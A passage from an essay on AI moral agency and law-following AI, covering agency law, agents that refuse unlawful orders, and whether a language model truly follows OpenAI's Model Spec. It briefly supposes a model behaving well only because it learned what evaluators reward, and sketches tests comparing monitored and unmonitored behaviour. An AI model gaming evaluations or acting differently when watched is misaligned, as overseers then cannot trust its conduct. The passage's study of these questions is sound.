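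Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently but feel no guilt or sympathy. This supports her claim that intelligence alone does not produce moral understanding. It is weaker evidence about sentience, because psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. They seem to lack particular emotions, and a being could have sensations without those emotions. Psychopaths can also learn and obey traffic law, and courts convict them when they break it. If Véliz is right that they cannot appreciate morality, then someone can follow legal rules without appreciating it.

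Other sceptics hold that different parts of agency require consciousness. Semler (2025) lists claims that intentions require conscious states, that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and that moral judgement must have a felt quality. Each claim would need its own defence, and someone could accept the last but reject the first two. On that view, a machine might be able to form plans and apply a rule but not make a moral judgement about it.

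Véliz's practical worry is easier to accept. If people blame algorithms, the companies that design and use them will escape blame and grow careless. But this is a reason to keep holding people responsible, whether or not machines are moral agents. A general is still responsible for an order even though the soldier who carried it out is also a moral agent.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

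Without settling any of these questions, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. They are concerned with agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit fraud or break into computers just as capably.

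*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits fraud for her employer cannot defend herself by saying she was told to. Agency law assumes that whoever acts for someone else has an "independent obligation to follow the law", so employers can't gain by having a subordinate commit crimes for them, as they could with a machine that had no such obligation.

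The danger is greatest when the employer is a state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government entrusts its powers to AI agents, it must verify that they will obey the law even when officials instruct them not to. Governments that wanted to commit crimes have always needed many people to carry them out, and some of those people refused. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle, but law-following machines might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Most of the sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, for example, were willing to shoot at people nobody had identified as combatants.

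The proposal would not protect Orwell's half-dressed soldier, because an agent that refuses every illegal order can still carry out a legal order to shoot him. It also cannot protect people from a government that changes the law before giving the order. And an agent that refuses orders is hard to reconcile with human control, because the machine is then overruling a human. Defenders can reply that it is applying rules that other humans made, much as a court does when it overrules a minister. But someone must be able to check and correct the machine's reading of the law, or its mistakes will stand.

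*Law-Following AI* needs no theory of consciousness because it is concerned with conduct. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also focuses on conduct, stating that AI agents that act in the world will "behaviorally either comply with or violate law", whatever their legal status. For many purposes, compliant behavior is enough. Someone whose savings are at stake wants an agent that does not steal, and need not ask what it thinks of the law on theft. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the more ambitious aims of designing systems that reason as lawyers do or, possibly, take Hart's internal point of view and accept law as a standard.

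A system that merely conforms to the law may stop doing so when its surroundings change, and its developers may not notice in time. A system that accepted the law as a standard would try to follow it even in untested situations, and would treat its own lapses as mistakes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also warns that laws written for people may permit acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an officer who approves a doubtful strike does limited damage, but copies of one program could approve ten thousand such strikes in an afternoon.

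### Does a model follow its Model Spec?

The closest existing example of a machine under written norms is a language model whose developer has published rules for it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how it wants its models to behave in the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

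OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Purves and colleagues assumed that the makers of a moral machine would have to write down every principle, but OpenAI is writing down fewer principles and exploring ways to teach its models why they matter.

Suppose a model answers a question honestly, as the Spec requires. It conforms to the Spec, but on Boghossian's account it follows the Spec only if it accepts the requirement and that acceptance explains the answer. The explanation might instead be that OpenAI rewarded honest answers and penalised dishonest ones in training. OpenAI's intending that result isn't enough, since a clock follows no rule even though its maker intends it to strike on the hour.

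Unlike the clock, a language model can read the rule. If a user gives it a new written instruction, its behaviour usually changes without further training, and it can apply the instruction to cases the user never mentioned. It can also detect that an earlier answer broke the instruction and revise that answer. These are some of the dispositions that made it reasonable to say that the veteran who lowers his rifle is following a rule. It seems fair to say that models sometimes follow written norms in this functional sense.

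It is much less clear that models accept the norms as a standard. A soldier who spares a medic only because his sergeant is watching follows the rule only while the sergeant is there. Similarly, a model might behave well because it has learned what evaluators reward. Researchers could compare how it acts when it has evidence that it is being monitored and when it has evidence that it is not. They could also give it an easy way to finish a task by breaking the Spec, and see whether it refuses and whether it reports a breach that no one else has noticed. Consistently good results would be evidence that the model does more than conform, although they would not show that it feels anything about the rule.

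Even a model that passed all these tests would fall short of the agent in the agency assumption, because it could not yet answer for a breach as people do. It can explain itself and apologise, but it has no money to compensate anyone, and no court could try it. If it gave harmful advice, the injured person would have to seek redress from OpenAI or whoever deployed the model. Legislators could change some of this, for example by requiring insurance for each AI agent, but the insurer would still be paying for someone else's conduct.

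The Model Spec also leaves the choice of norms with people. OpenAI wrote the five values and can replace them, and the first directs the models back to what humans intend. An army that gave its weapons a similar document would have to decide what to write in it about pumping stations, half-dressed soldiers and orders that are lawful but cruel. If a later government rewrote those passages, a weapon designed to follow its instructions faithfully would apply the new version the same day, whereas an officer who disagreed could object, resign or tell a journalist.
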